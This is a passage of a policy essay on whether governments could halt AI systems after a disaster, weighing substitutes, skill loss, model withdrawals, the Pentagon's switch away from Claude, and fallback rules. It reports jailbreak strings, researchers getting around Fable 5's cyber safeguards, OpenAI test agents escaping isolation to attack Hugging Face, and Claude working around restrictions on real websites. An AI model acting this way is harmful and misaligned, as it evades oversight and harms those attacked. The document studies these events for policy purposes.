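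The last column of the table matters more for the argument about dependence. Even at an elasticity of 0.2, the loss shrinks from 68 to about 6 percent once the share of workers and machines on the failed tasks rises from 1 to about 6 percent. This calculation is idealized because it assumes that anyone can do the work, and a payroll clerk cannot take over air traffic control. Still, the 68 percent loss is the loss before anyone changes jobs, and how long it lasts depends on how many people still know how to do the work.

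Jones and Tonetti cannot settle that question, because they assume that people never take back a task once a machine has taken it over. This is a reasonable way to simplify a study of change over decades, but a study of a halt has to ask whether people could take tasks back. Their model does allow people to do any task in principle, though less productively.

### How far AI has spread

The Carnegie study's claim that critical industries increasingly rely on AI for their core operations is plausible, but good figures on dependence are scarce. The US Census Bureau asks companies whether they have used AI to produce goods and services in the past two weeks. The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* weighted the companies' answers by number of employees and estimated in late 2025 that 11 percent of Americans were using AI at work. That share had fallen slightly,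 and it had fallen sharply at the largest companies. The estimate is a year old and probably too low for late 2026.

A newer count of AI users would not show how much they depend on it either. A law firm that drafts letters with AI and a water company that controls its pumps with AI would both count as users, but only the water company's customers would notice a halt within hours. Measuring dependence would require asking users what would stop working without AI, and for how long.

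Studies of what AI could do give much higher figures. *What work can robots do?* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds that about 80 percent of American job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to language models or robots. Robots account for 34 percentage points of that, so language models could do, or help with, at least 46 percent. But robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have, that share will reach 10 percent in 40 years.

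So people will probably go on doing most physical work for some time, and they would still be doing it if AI were halted. Some observers expect faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes the remaining obstacles in robotics as fairly ordinary engineering problems, and predicts that most limits on growth after 2030 will not involve human labor.

Industries that don't use much AI would be poor substitutes for those that do, since plumbers, for example, cannot process bank payments. In the earlier cases, the replacement usually came from the same industry, such as another airliner or another maker of heparin. The spread of AI across industries would still matter, because they would all be looking for spare staff at once. Germany coped with the loss of Russian gas partly because its neighbors took on some of the shortage. If every country had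 halted the same models, no neighbor could help in that way.

### Staff and skill

Some employers already cite AI as the reason for cutting staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) report in *The AI Layoff Trap* that American employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts announced in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, AI became the most common reason, cited for about a fifth of announced cuts. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees in February 2026.

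These are employers' own explanations, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting they hired too many people. Laid-off workers also keep their skills, so for a year or two a company might be able to rehire them. In the longer term, though, a profession that stops training beginners will run out of experts, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early signs that AI is displacing entry-level workers most.

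Their main argument is that each company keeps all the savings from automating, while most of the resulting loss in consumer spending falls on its rivals. Something similar probably applies to keeping staff who can work without AI. A company pays their full wages, but much of the benefit goes to everyone else, because a government can halt AI with less disruption if companies have such staff. Companies will therefore tend to keep too few of them.

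In the best-known study of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centers that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the change. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors were experienced, so beginners' mistakes do not explain the fall.

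Critics doubt that AI caused the whole decline. The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for the three months, so other changes at the centers could have lowered the rate. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and busier doctors may have missed more. Venet Osmani, a health-AI researcher, raised this point and also thought three months was too short for such experienced doctors to lose their skill. The size of the decline is also uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

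Even at face value, the result supports the dependence argument less than people often suppose. Doctors working without AI found adenomas about 79 percent as often as before. That would mean more missed cancers, which is a serious harm, but the doctors would still provide most of the service, so they would count as a substitute under the definition used for reactors and aircraft.

Older research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, though some were rusty. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. This is a worrying sign for dependence on AI, because language models mostly take over mental tasks.

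People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had never used a chatbot, those who practiced mathematics with a standard one solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly but did 17 percent worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints written by teachers, instead of answers, removed most of the harm. So the way people use AI affects how much skill they keep, and employers could design training accordingly if they had a reason to.

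Even skilled workers cannot replace AI if the old way of working has disappeared. The philosopher Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, expects companies to rebuild human work around AI to make the AI reliable, much as Waymo first ran its driverless taxis in suburbs with new roads and sunny weather. A doctor can still do a colonoscopy with the same instrument when the AI is off. But an insurer that has closed its claims offices and designed its forms for machines to read would have to reverse those changes as well as rebuild its employees' skills.

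### Whether competing models fail together

If a government halts one AI model, customers can switch to another unless it has the same fault. Baxter's heparin could be replaced in 2008 only because tests showed that its competitor's heparin was clean.

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so competition among the leading companies may provide less variety than it appears to.

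But giving the same wrong answer to an exam question is very different from causing the same disaster. Earlier work on attacks found big differences between models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made freely available models ignore their safety training, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked in most attempts against GPT-3.5 but in only about 2 percent against Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to test competing models after a disaster before assuming they are unsafe.

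Competing models, however different, can also fail together when the companies that run them rent the same data centers. Pendleton and colleagues warned in an earlier paper that a handful of cloud companies now run much of what people use every day, and several large outages have since confirmed this.

An order halting all models would make these differences irrelevant. Regulators might issue one if they could not tell which model was responsible, or if they blamed a training method that every company used. The FAA's groundings covered aircraft likely to share the same unsafe condition. By that standard, a fault in one company's data would lead to a much narrower halt than a fault in a common training method. So the claim that competitors could not help is strongest when the whole technology is halted, and weak for most halts of individual products.

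### Delta's manual workarounds

On the Sunday before Thanksgiving 2026, according to Neely, Delta Air Lines lost the automated system that calculates each aircraft's weight and balance. Pilots need these figures to take off safely, though the calculation is a tiny part of the cost of a flight. Crews could use manual workarounds because people still knew how to do the task, but Delta delayed more than 1,000 flights.

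Neely presents the outage as a demonstration of Jones and Tonetti's weak links, and it partly is, because a cheap task held up much expensive equipment. But the manual methods also kept aircraft flying, though late, on one of the busiest days of the year. The system was ordinary automation, and there is no evidence that AI was involved in the failure. The outage was also short and affected only one airline, so Delta's passengers could use other carriers and its staff did not have to keep up the manual methods for weeks.

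Nine days earlier, a fault in the aviation network had led the FAA to stop all flights in the United States for several hours. Neely blames a newly installed router in Arkansas, while Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, mention a new fiber optic cable. Either way, controllers had no manual method that could keep the whole country's traffic moving, so the industry had a working fallback for one task but not for another.

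Hanna and Muldowney, critics of the AI industry, suspect that outages like these have more to do with neglected old software and thin staffing than with code written by AI. In their view, companies that cut workers to raise productivity have lost people who knew how the older systems worked. They offer little direct evidence that this explains the November outages, and they doubt that private companies will ever publish a full account. If they are right, organizations can lose their fallback before AI takes over the work, because the people who knew the manual method have already left.

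## The argument that AI can still be stopped, and what withdrawals have shown

The claim that AI has no substitute is mostly a forecast. Critics of this claim argue that governments could still stop AI after a disaster, because older models, rival models and people would remain to do the work. Two American decisions in 2026 partly test that argument. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and between February and October the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models with those of its competitors.

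### What a halt would leave in place

AI companies usually keep older models on sale when they release a new one. If a company had to withdraw its latest model because of a fault, customers could go back to the previous one, as airlines did with the A320's software, or switch to a competitor. Some of these replacements might have the same fault. But even an order halting all advanced models would probably leave simpler ones running.

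People would also remain if AI were withdrawn, and how much of its work they could do depends partly on how slowly employers have adopted it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that new AI abilities take a long time to affect the economy because organizations first have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. The writer Derek Thompson, who is debating them, agrees and points to ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5 percent. But national job figures, like counts of AI users, are weak evidence about dependence on AI.

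Kapoor and Narayanan also observe that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. This undermines the last step of the dependence argument, which assumes that the economy will already rely on AI by the time AI can cause a disaster. If AI's capabilities, and the danger they bring, grow faster than its adoption, a disaster could come before the economy depends on AI too heavily to halt it.

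They do not draw that conclusion themselves. They oppose restricting models, partly because rival countries can match the best ones within months and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. Their objection points to something missing from the rule for when halting is worthwhile. A rival model that can do the halted model's useful work may also be able to do its dangerous work. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, other airliners without its faulty software carried the passengers. But if criminals had been using a halted AI model to break into computers, they could switch to a rival model as easily as everyone else.

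Let t be the share of the danger that would move to other models. A halt then pays when

pH(1 − t) > V(1 − s).

With the figures used earlier, a service worth $100 million a day and an expected harm of $40 million a day, the share that the substitute must cover rises quickly:

| Share of the danger that moves to other models (t) | Expected harm avoided per day | Share of the service a substitute must cover (s) |
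| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $40 million | more than 60% |
| 50% | $20 million | more than 80% |
| 90% | $4 million | more than 96% |
| 99% | $0.4 million | more than 99.6% |

If one model has a fault that its rivals lack, t is close to zero and the case resembles the grounding of an aircraft. If people are misusing an ability that many models have, halting one model achieves little, even if customers can easily replace it. Halting every model would reduce t, but it would also reduce s, and people could keep using open-weight copies they had already downloaded.

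### Stopping new models while old ones run

Governments could instead stop companies from training or releasing more capable models and leave existing services alone. Nobody would lose a service they already had, because current models would substitute for the ones not yet built. AI companies and their investors would feel the slower progress at once, but most other people would hardly notice it, much as few Germans noticed the deaths from coal smoke.

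Something like this has happened on a small scale. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI, under protest, delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June at the US government's request and released it in July. That month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to slow down automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators in companies and agreeing on checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

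If the incumbents are asking for a slowdown, their political power may be less of an obstacle than usual. But endorsing a slowdown commits them to little, and one that binds everyone would protect the companies already in the lead.

Stopping training also does nothing about a dangerous model already in use, and after a disaster officials would want to remove the model that caused it. A training ban is politically attractive because it might satisfy the public's demand for action without the disruption of halting AI already in use, but it may be of little use in the first weeks.

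### Whether fear would outweigh the cost

Some people expect an AI disaster to frighten governments into a halt regardless of what they would give up. The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) made this case in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Pessimists had argued that COVID-19 killed millions of people yet did little to improve preparations for the next pandemic. lc replied that a pandemic is a natural event, whereas an industrial accident gives the public someone to blame. The post's main example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which "didn't even conclusively kill any particular person." By lc's account, campaigners then got nuclear power regulated so heavily that new American plants made no economic sense. lc expected "a near shutdown of AI research" if the media could blame a big technology company for millions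 of deaths.

The history is less favorable than lc suggests. American nuclear power was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident, and the accident did not halt it. New construction ended, but most American reactors kept running, and the undamaged one at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985. The example therefore supports the idea that governments might stop the training of new AI models much better than the idea that they would switch off models people already use, though lc's post was about research.

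Commenters on the post raised other doubts. Rob Bensinger thought its title was too confident, since a disaster might speed up AI development as easily as slow it down. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead detonating in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that hacked the controls, others blaming terrorists or an accident, and the public still unsure a year later. lc's argument depends on there being a clear culprit, and there may not be one after an AI disaster.

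Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want governments to halt the development of more capable AI but doubt that a disaster would make them do it. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably involve a weaker system, and companies could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist used AI to engineer a disease, for instance, companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. The pressure to keep using AI would then come with pressure to develop it faster. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, they also reject a view they attribute to Google's chief executive, that people will rally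 to prevent a catastrophe as the risk grows.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence also complicates the substitute view. Before 2020, some biologists were making viruses more dangerous to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance should have been enough to end this research. By their account, few scientists do it and its benefits have been negligible, so society would hardly need a substitute. Yet as of August 2025 most of it continued, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. If they are right about the benefits, society can fail to halt a technology even when it would lose little by doing so.

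They accept that a disaster could provoke a harsh response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and saw an opportunity. They say someone could use a minor AI disaster in the same way if people in government had a plan ready. Kingdon's theory of policy windows similarly suggests preparing a plan in advance.

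Researchers at Chatham House, a British policy institute, are more hopeful about what a crisis could achieve. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think that binding international rules on AI may become possible only after one. They identify four things that help:

- People see the event as a shared crisis rather than an isolated failure.
- Someone has the recognized authority to act quickly.
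- Laws, forums or emergency procedures for acting already exist.
- The main countries and companies have enough reason to keep the new rules in force.

These are conditions for new rules, however, and governments often adopt new rules while keeping a technology running. In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, one of their main examples, governments guaranteed and bailed out banks to keep them open, and tightened the rules later. Few services are harder to replace than banking. After Chernobyl, another of their examples, countries agreed on nuclear safety conventions while the plant's other reactors went back into operation. After an AI disaster, countries could likewise agree on a treaty without taking any model out of use.

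### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organizations could use it, to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it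 explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline.

Most users had an alternative. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic told customers that all its other models would stay available. These included Claude Opus 4.8, which was less capable than Fable 5 but had been used by many people days earlier. Rival companies' models were also unaffected.

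Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but those users had only three days to start relying on it. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes a complaint that British companies had been "testing" the model and British hospitals "piloting" it. People who are trying out a tool can usually still do the job without it. The withdrawal shows that a government can remove a leading AI model within hours, but not what would have happened if the model had been in use for years.

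The organizations using Mythos 5 were worse off. Anthropic describes the model as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, so they had no equal replacement. Cybersecurity experts warned that the order could backfire because defenders use the same tools as attackers, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Parts of the National Security Agency, which handles American electronic intelligence, also lost Mythos 5 that month. DiMolfetta's headline, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), links the loss to the White House, while a report by the same journalist for a sister publication mentions the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic.

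On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. The users with no equal replacement therefore regained access first, even though their version had fewer safeguards, much as infants with metabolic disorders kept their formula in 2022. This order fits the substitute view, but a government worried about foreigners would also have let these organizations back first, because they were American and trusted.

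Anthropic denied that the withdrawal had prevented much harm. It tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, t was close to one for this technique, and even an excellent substitute could not have made the halt worthwhile. Anthropic wanted its product back, but it listed the models it had tested. Perez points out that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government may have feared that someone would find a more serious way around the safeguards, and Anthropic's tests do not rule that out.

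The models came back after Anthropic trained an additional filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that some users soon complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions in biology. As with most of the aircraft groundings, the halt lasted roughly as long as it took to make a repair that officials would accept. There is little sign that a shortage of AI forced the government to give way.

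Politics may explain the halt better than the danger or the availability of a substitute. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, and a government on better terms with the company might have asked for a new filter without taking the model away. The administration had only asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce."

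### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The conflict began over contract terms that barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep the terms, but the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for "all lawful purposes." In late February 2026 the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using the company's products, and the administration allowed six months for the change. The two sides have been in court since.

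The military used Claude for important work, including analyzing intelligence in its Maven system, which the contractor Palantir supplies. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, admitted that the department had been "solely reliant on one model," which he called a mistake. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's estimate that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models by then. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

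*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article carried by Prensa Libre, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago," but the BBC described the system's move to other models as recent. Both accounts could be true if Palantir replaced Claude early in most of Maven and later in the rest, but nobody has published a timetable.

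It is also unclear how well the replacements work. Michael said that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations (Belfiore 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). But Michael was defending a decision that his department was fighting over in court, and Sankar was speaking as a contractor to that department. An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems, but blamed the limits of the military's unclassified AI platform, such as its lack of agents, rather than the models that had replaced Claude.

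This was a phase-out, but its timing suggests how fast a sudden halt could go. Competing models were on the market from the first day, yet the Pentagon, a wealthy and determined customer, still had about a tenth of its classified work to move after more than six months. Even a model with good rivals can be hard to replace quickly, because someone has to connect the new one to secure networks, test it and retrain staff. After a disaster, the Pentagon would have had to choose between doing without AI in some of its systems and keeping the suspect model running while it switched.

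Neither this case nor the withdrawal of Fable 5 followed a disaster, and in both the replacements were mostly other AI. The two cases are good evidence that AI use can continue when particular products are halted, but the Pentagon never had to find out whether people could replace AI.

### Italy's ban and the effects of outages

Italy provided a closer test of doing without the technology, although AI was then much less capable. On 31 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The authority was concerned about privacy and children's access, so this halt did not follow a disaster either.

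In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. At the same time, Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location, so at least part of the recovery probably came from people getting around the ban rather than finding a substitute.

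The large fall may not be real. In a later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, so few programmers had organized their work around it. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a ban would affect programmers in 2026, many of whom hand whole tasks to AI agents.

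Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that people traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to make sense of the news and did not switch to another tool straight away.

An outage is a poor model of a halt, though, because users expect the service back within hours and many of them wait. The loss in the first hour may therefore look worse than it would in the second week of a halt, when people have found other ways to work. For work that cannot wait, such as controlling a power grid, the loss would instead grow with time, because operators might cover for an hour's outage without any damage, but two weeks would exhaust them.

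### What stopped after the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, is a better guide to how governments might respond to an AI accident, because AI agents did the damage. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards removed. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

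Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez quotes OpenAI as saying that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped it, so the defenders seem to have been using AI too. An order halting every model could have deprived them of that defense.

No government appears to have ordered a wider halt. ChatGPT stayed in service, and OpenAI released more capable models that autumn. Officials responded through the courts and regulators. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

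The substitute view does not explain well why OpenAI's models were not halted. Customers could have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, as the Pentagon was then doing in the opposite direction, so a halt would have been disruptive but possible. The limited harm and where the agents were running explain the decision more easily. The agents were in an internal test with reduced safeguards, and officials could reasonably think that withdrawing the public version of ChatGPT would not have prevented the attack. But the amount of harm plainly did not decide which company lost its product, because a month earlier the government had removed Fable 5 from public use over a technique that, as far as Anthropic knew, had harmed nobody.

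Anthropic later imposed a narrow halt on itself. In October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The halt caused very little disruption, because Claude stayed on sale and the company could presumably run many of the same tests on simulated websites. The decision was also internal and required no public authority.

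### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to measure how common stops are. He started with about 1,400 reported incidents in which AI had done harm. Two language models from different companies independently coded each one, following rules he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, roughly 80 percent, or about 970, involved no stop.

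Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the coding also recorded what was missing. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system, while for harms involving information, money or society at large, it was mostly legal or institutional authority. Neither is the lack of a substitute, but this is only weak evidence against the substitute view, because an official who knows that a halt would be too disruptive may never seek the authority to order one.

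There are also reasons to be cautious about the 80 percent figure. Public reports of an incident may not mention that a company later switched something off, so the true share of stops may be higher. Using two models guards against the quirks of either one, but Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people. The category of incidents is also broad. When a chatbot gives one person bad advice, the harm may be over before anyone hears of it, and few people would expect the whole service to close.

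A more useful number would be the share of the most serious incidents that led to a stop, with a record of what users could switch to in each case. Perez's two categories do suggest that a government could have a good substitute for a dangerous AI system and still be unable to stop it. In June 2026 the United States had to use an export control to withdraw a model from its own citizens. This was possible because one company ran the model on computers it controlled. A government could not recall an open-weight model that way, since thousands of people might already have copies.

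## Keeping a substitute ready: fallback duties, exit plans and drills

The first reactor at Oi produced power about three weeks after the decision to restart it because staff had kept it ready, while Armenia's Metsamor took about two years. If substitutes affect halts, preparing them before a disaster gives officials more choices afterward. A fallback is an alternative way of delivering a service, kept in working order before the usual technology is halted. Financial regulators have gone furthest in checking whether alternatives exist, and their rules already cover some of the companies that sell AI.

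### Measuring how hard a supplier is to replace

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, scores the world's largest banks by how much damage their failure would do. Substitutability makes up a fifth of the score. The Committee measures it by each bank's share of four activities: holding securities for clients (custody), processing payments, underwriting new shares and bonds, and trading. Custody and payments each count twice as much as underwriting or trading.

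A bank with 12 percent of custody, 9 percent of payments and 3 percent each of underwriting and trading would have a weighted share of 8 percent. The Committee would count only 5 percent, because it caps this part of the score to keep it from dominating the results of a few specialist banks. As a result, the score does not distinguish well among the banks that customers would find hardest to replace.

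A high total score requires a bank to fund itself with more of its shareholders' money. This makes failure less likely but doesn't help customers move elsewhere if the bank fails. The score also in effect measures market share, so two banks that each handle 9 percent of payments look the same even if one bank's customers could switch in a day and the other's would need a year.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, comes closer to measuring what a halt would do. It lets regulators designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. They consider four things:

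- how badly the supplier's failure would disrupt financial services
- how important the firms that depend on it are
- how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, including through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

To judge how replaceable a supplier is, regulators look at whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones, and at the time, money and risk involved in moving data and work to them. They started from registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). For services that support critical functions, each firm also records how easily it could replace the supplier, whether it has an exit plan and whether it has identified an alternative. This is close to measuring s before a disaster, where s is the share of a service that a substitute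 can cover. But the firms are assessing themselves, and most have probably never tried to switch.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the supplier's services are and how many firms use them. In 2022 the regulators proposed also considering how easily firms could replace the supplier.

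The EU's first list, of November 2025, has 19 suppliers, which TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes as cloud companies, data center operators, telecoms providers and specialist financial technology firms. Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the British list had reached nine by 17 November 2026. Neither list includes a company whose main business is AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

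But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists, and banks can buy leading AI models through their cloud services. The registers may therefore record a bank's dependence on an AI developer as dependence on a cloud company. Regulators don't necessarily oversee the AI in such cases, because British oversight covers only specified services, not a supplier's whole business.

### Exit plans and the problem of time

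Suppliers caused about a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). DORA requires financial firms to have exit plans for services that support critical functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its customers. It has to identify alternatives, plan how to move its data to them or bring the work in-house, and test the plan.

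The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working. This helps in a price dispute or when a supplier is slowly declining, but it would help little if a government ordered a model shut off the same day, as happened with Claude Fable 5. Even six months' notice was not enough for the Pentagon to replace the single model it relied on.

DORA also lets national regulators, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks the regulators identified. But they must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. In effect, the speed of a halt depends on how ready the substitutes are. That is sensible when the danger is slow, but when it is urgent, the firms with the worst exit plans could delay the halt for everyone else.

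British bank regulators also expect plans for a "stressed exit", in which the supplier fails suddenly. This is a better model for an AI halt, but a bank can meet the expectation by planning to switch to another supplier. That plan would be useless if a government had stopped every supplier's models.

Exit plans may soon matter outside finance. Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, describes amendments that the British government proposed in August. On national security grounds, ministers could order companies in energy, water, transport, health and other sectors to stop buying from a supplier, or to disable or remove its products. These product-level halts would presumably extend to AI suppliers. Ministers could keep the supplier's name secret and forbid the company from discussing the order, so the supplier's other customers might have no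 warning that they needed a fallback.

### What AI laws require

AI laws deal more with stopping a system than with keeping services running after it stops. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop provisions in seven, from the EU, California, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only three of the seven provide for stopping a system while it is running. None of the 40 requires a hospital, bank or utility to be able to deliver its service without AI.

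The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a ready substitute, but it falls well short. It requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, and it lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. Backups, however, are optional. Developers "may" use redundancy to make a high-risk system robust, and this "may" include backup plans.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the largest AI models, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September for reasons mostly unrelated to the shutdown clause.

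Even so, the clause recognized that stopping AI can do harm. It directed developers to consider the value of the service that nothing replaces, which is V(1 − s) in the rule for when halting is worthwhile, but it gave nobody a duty to raise s. It also left the judgment to a company that would lose money from a shutdown and might not know which power stations or hospitals used its model. A developer could have cited the clause as a reason to keep a dangerous model running.

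The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, goes a little further. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. The Secretary would have to consider requiring certain measures, including moving dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version." By early October the bill had not moved past a House subcommittee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

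Some American proposals would instead make AI itself more secure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a call for the federal cybersecurity agency to lead the protection of models and data centers. This could prevent outages, but it would not help anyone manage without AI. Officials might also find it harder to switch off something they had formally declared critical.

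### A duty to keep a minimum service running

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a defined minimum service whenever AI is interrupted. They would have to keep enough running to triage patients, authorize payments or maintain the water supply, but would not have to restore normal service. Rules for each sector would set the minimum. The regulator would also need a plan for working without the systems it had ordered shut down.

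Setting different minimums for different sectors makes sense because some failures do much more harm than others. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank whose AI sends an unneeded fraud alert with a utility whose AI-enabled controls fail, leaving homes without power or water. They also point out that AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and that the companies providing these increasingly use AI. It would be wise to set the minimum for power first, because most other fallbacks need electricity.

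According to Perez, existing continuity law does not impose such a duty, but the rules he cites are all American. British financial rules come close to imposing one. Since March 2025, banks and insurers must be able to keep each important service within an "impact tolerance", the most disruption they judge tolerable, in severe but plausible scenarios. If regulators named a halt of all advanced AI as one of those scenarios, banks would need a fallback that didn't use it, and no new law would be necessary. But banks usually express these tolerances in hours or days, and a bank that can catch up after a two-day outage may have no way of operating through a month-long halt.

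### A hospital with three fallbacks

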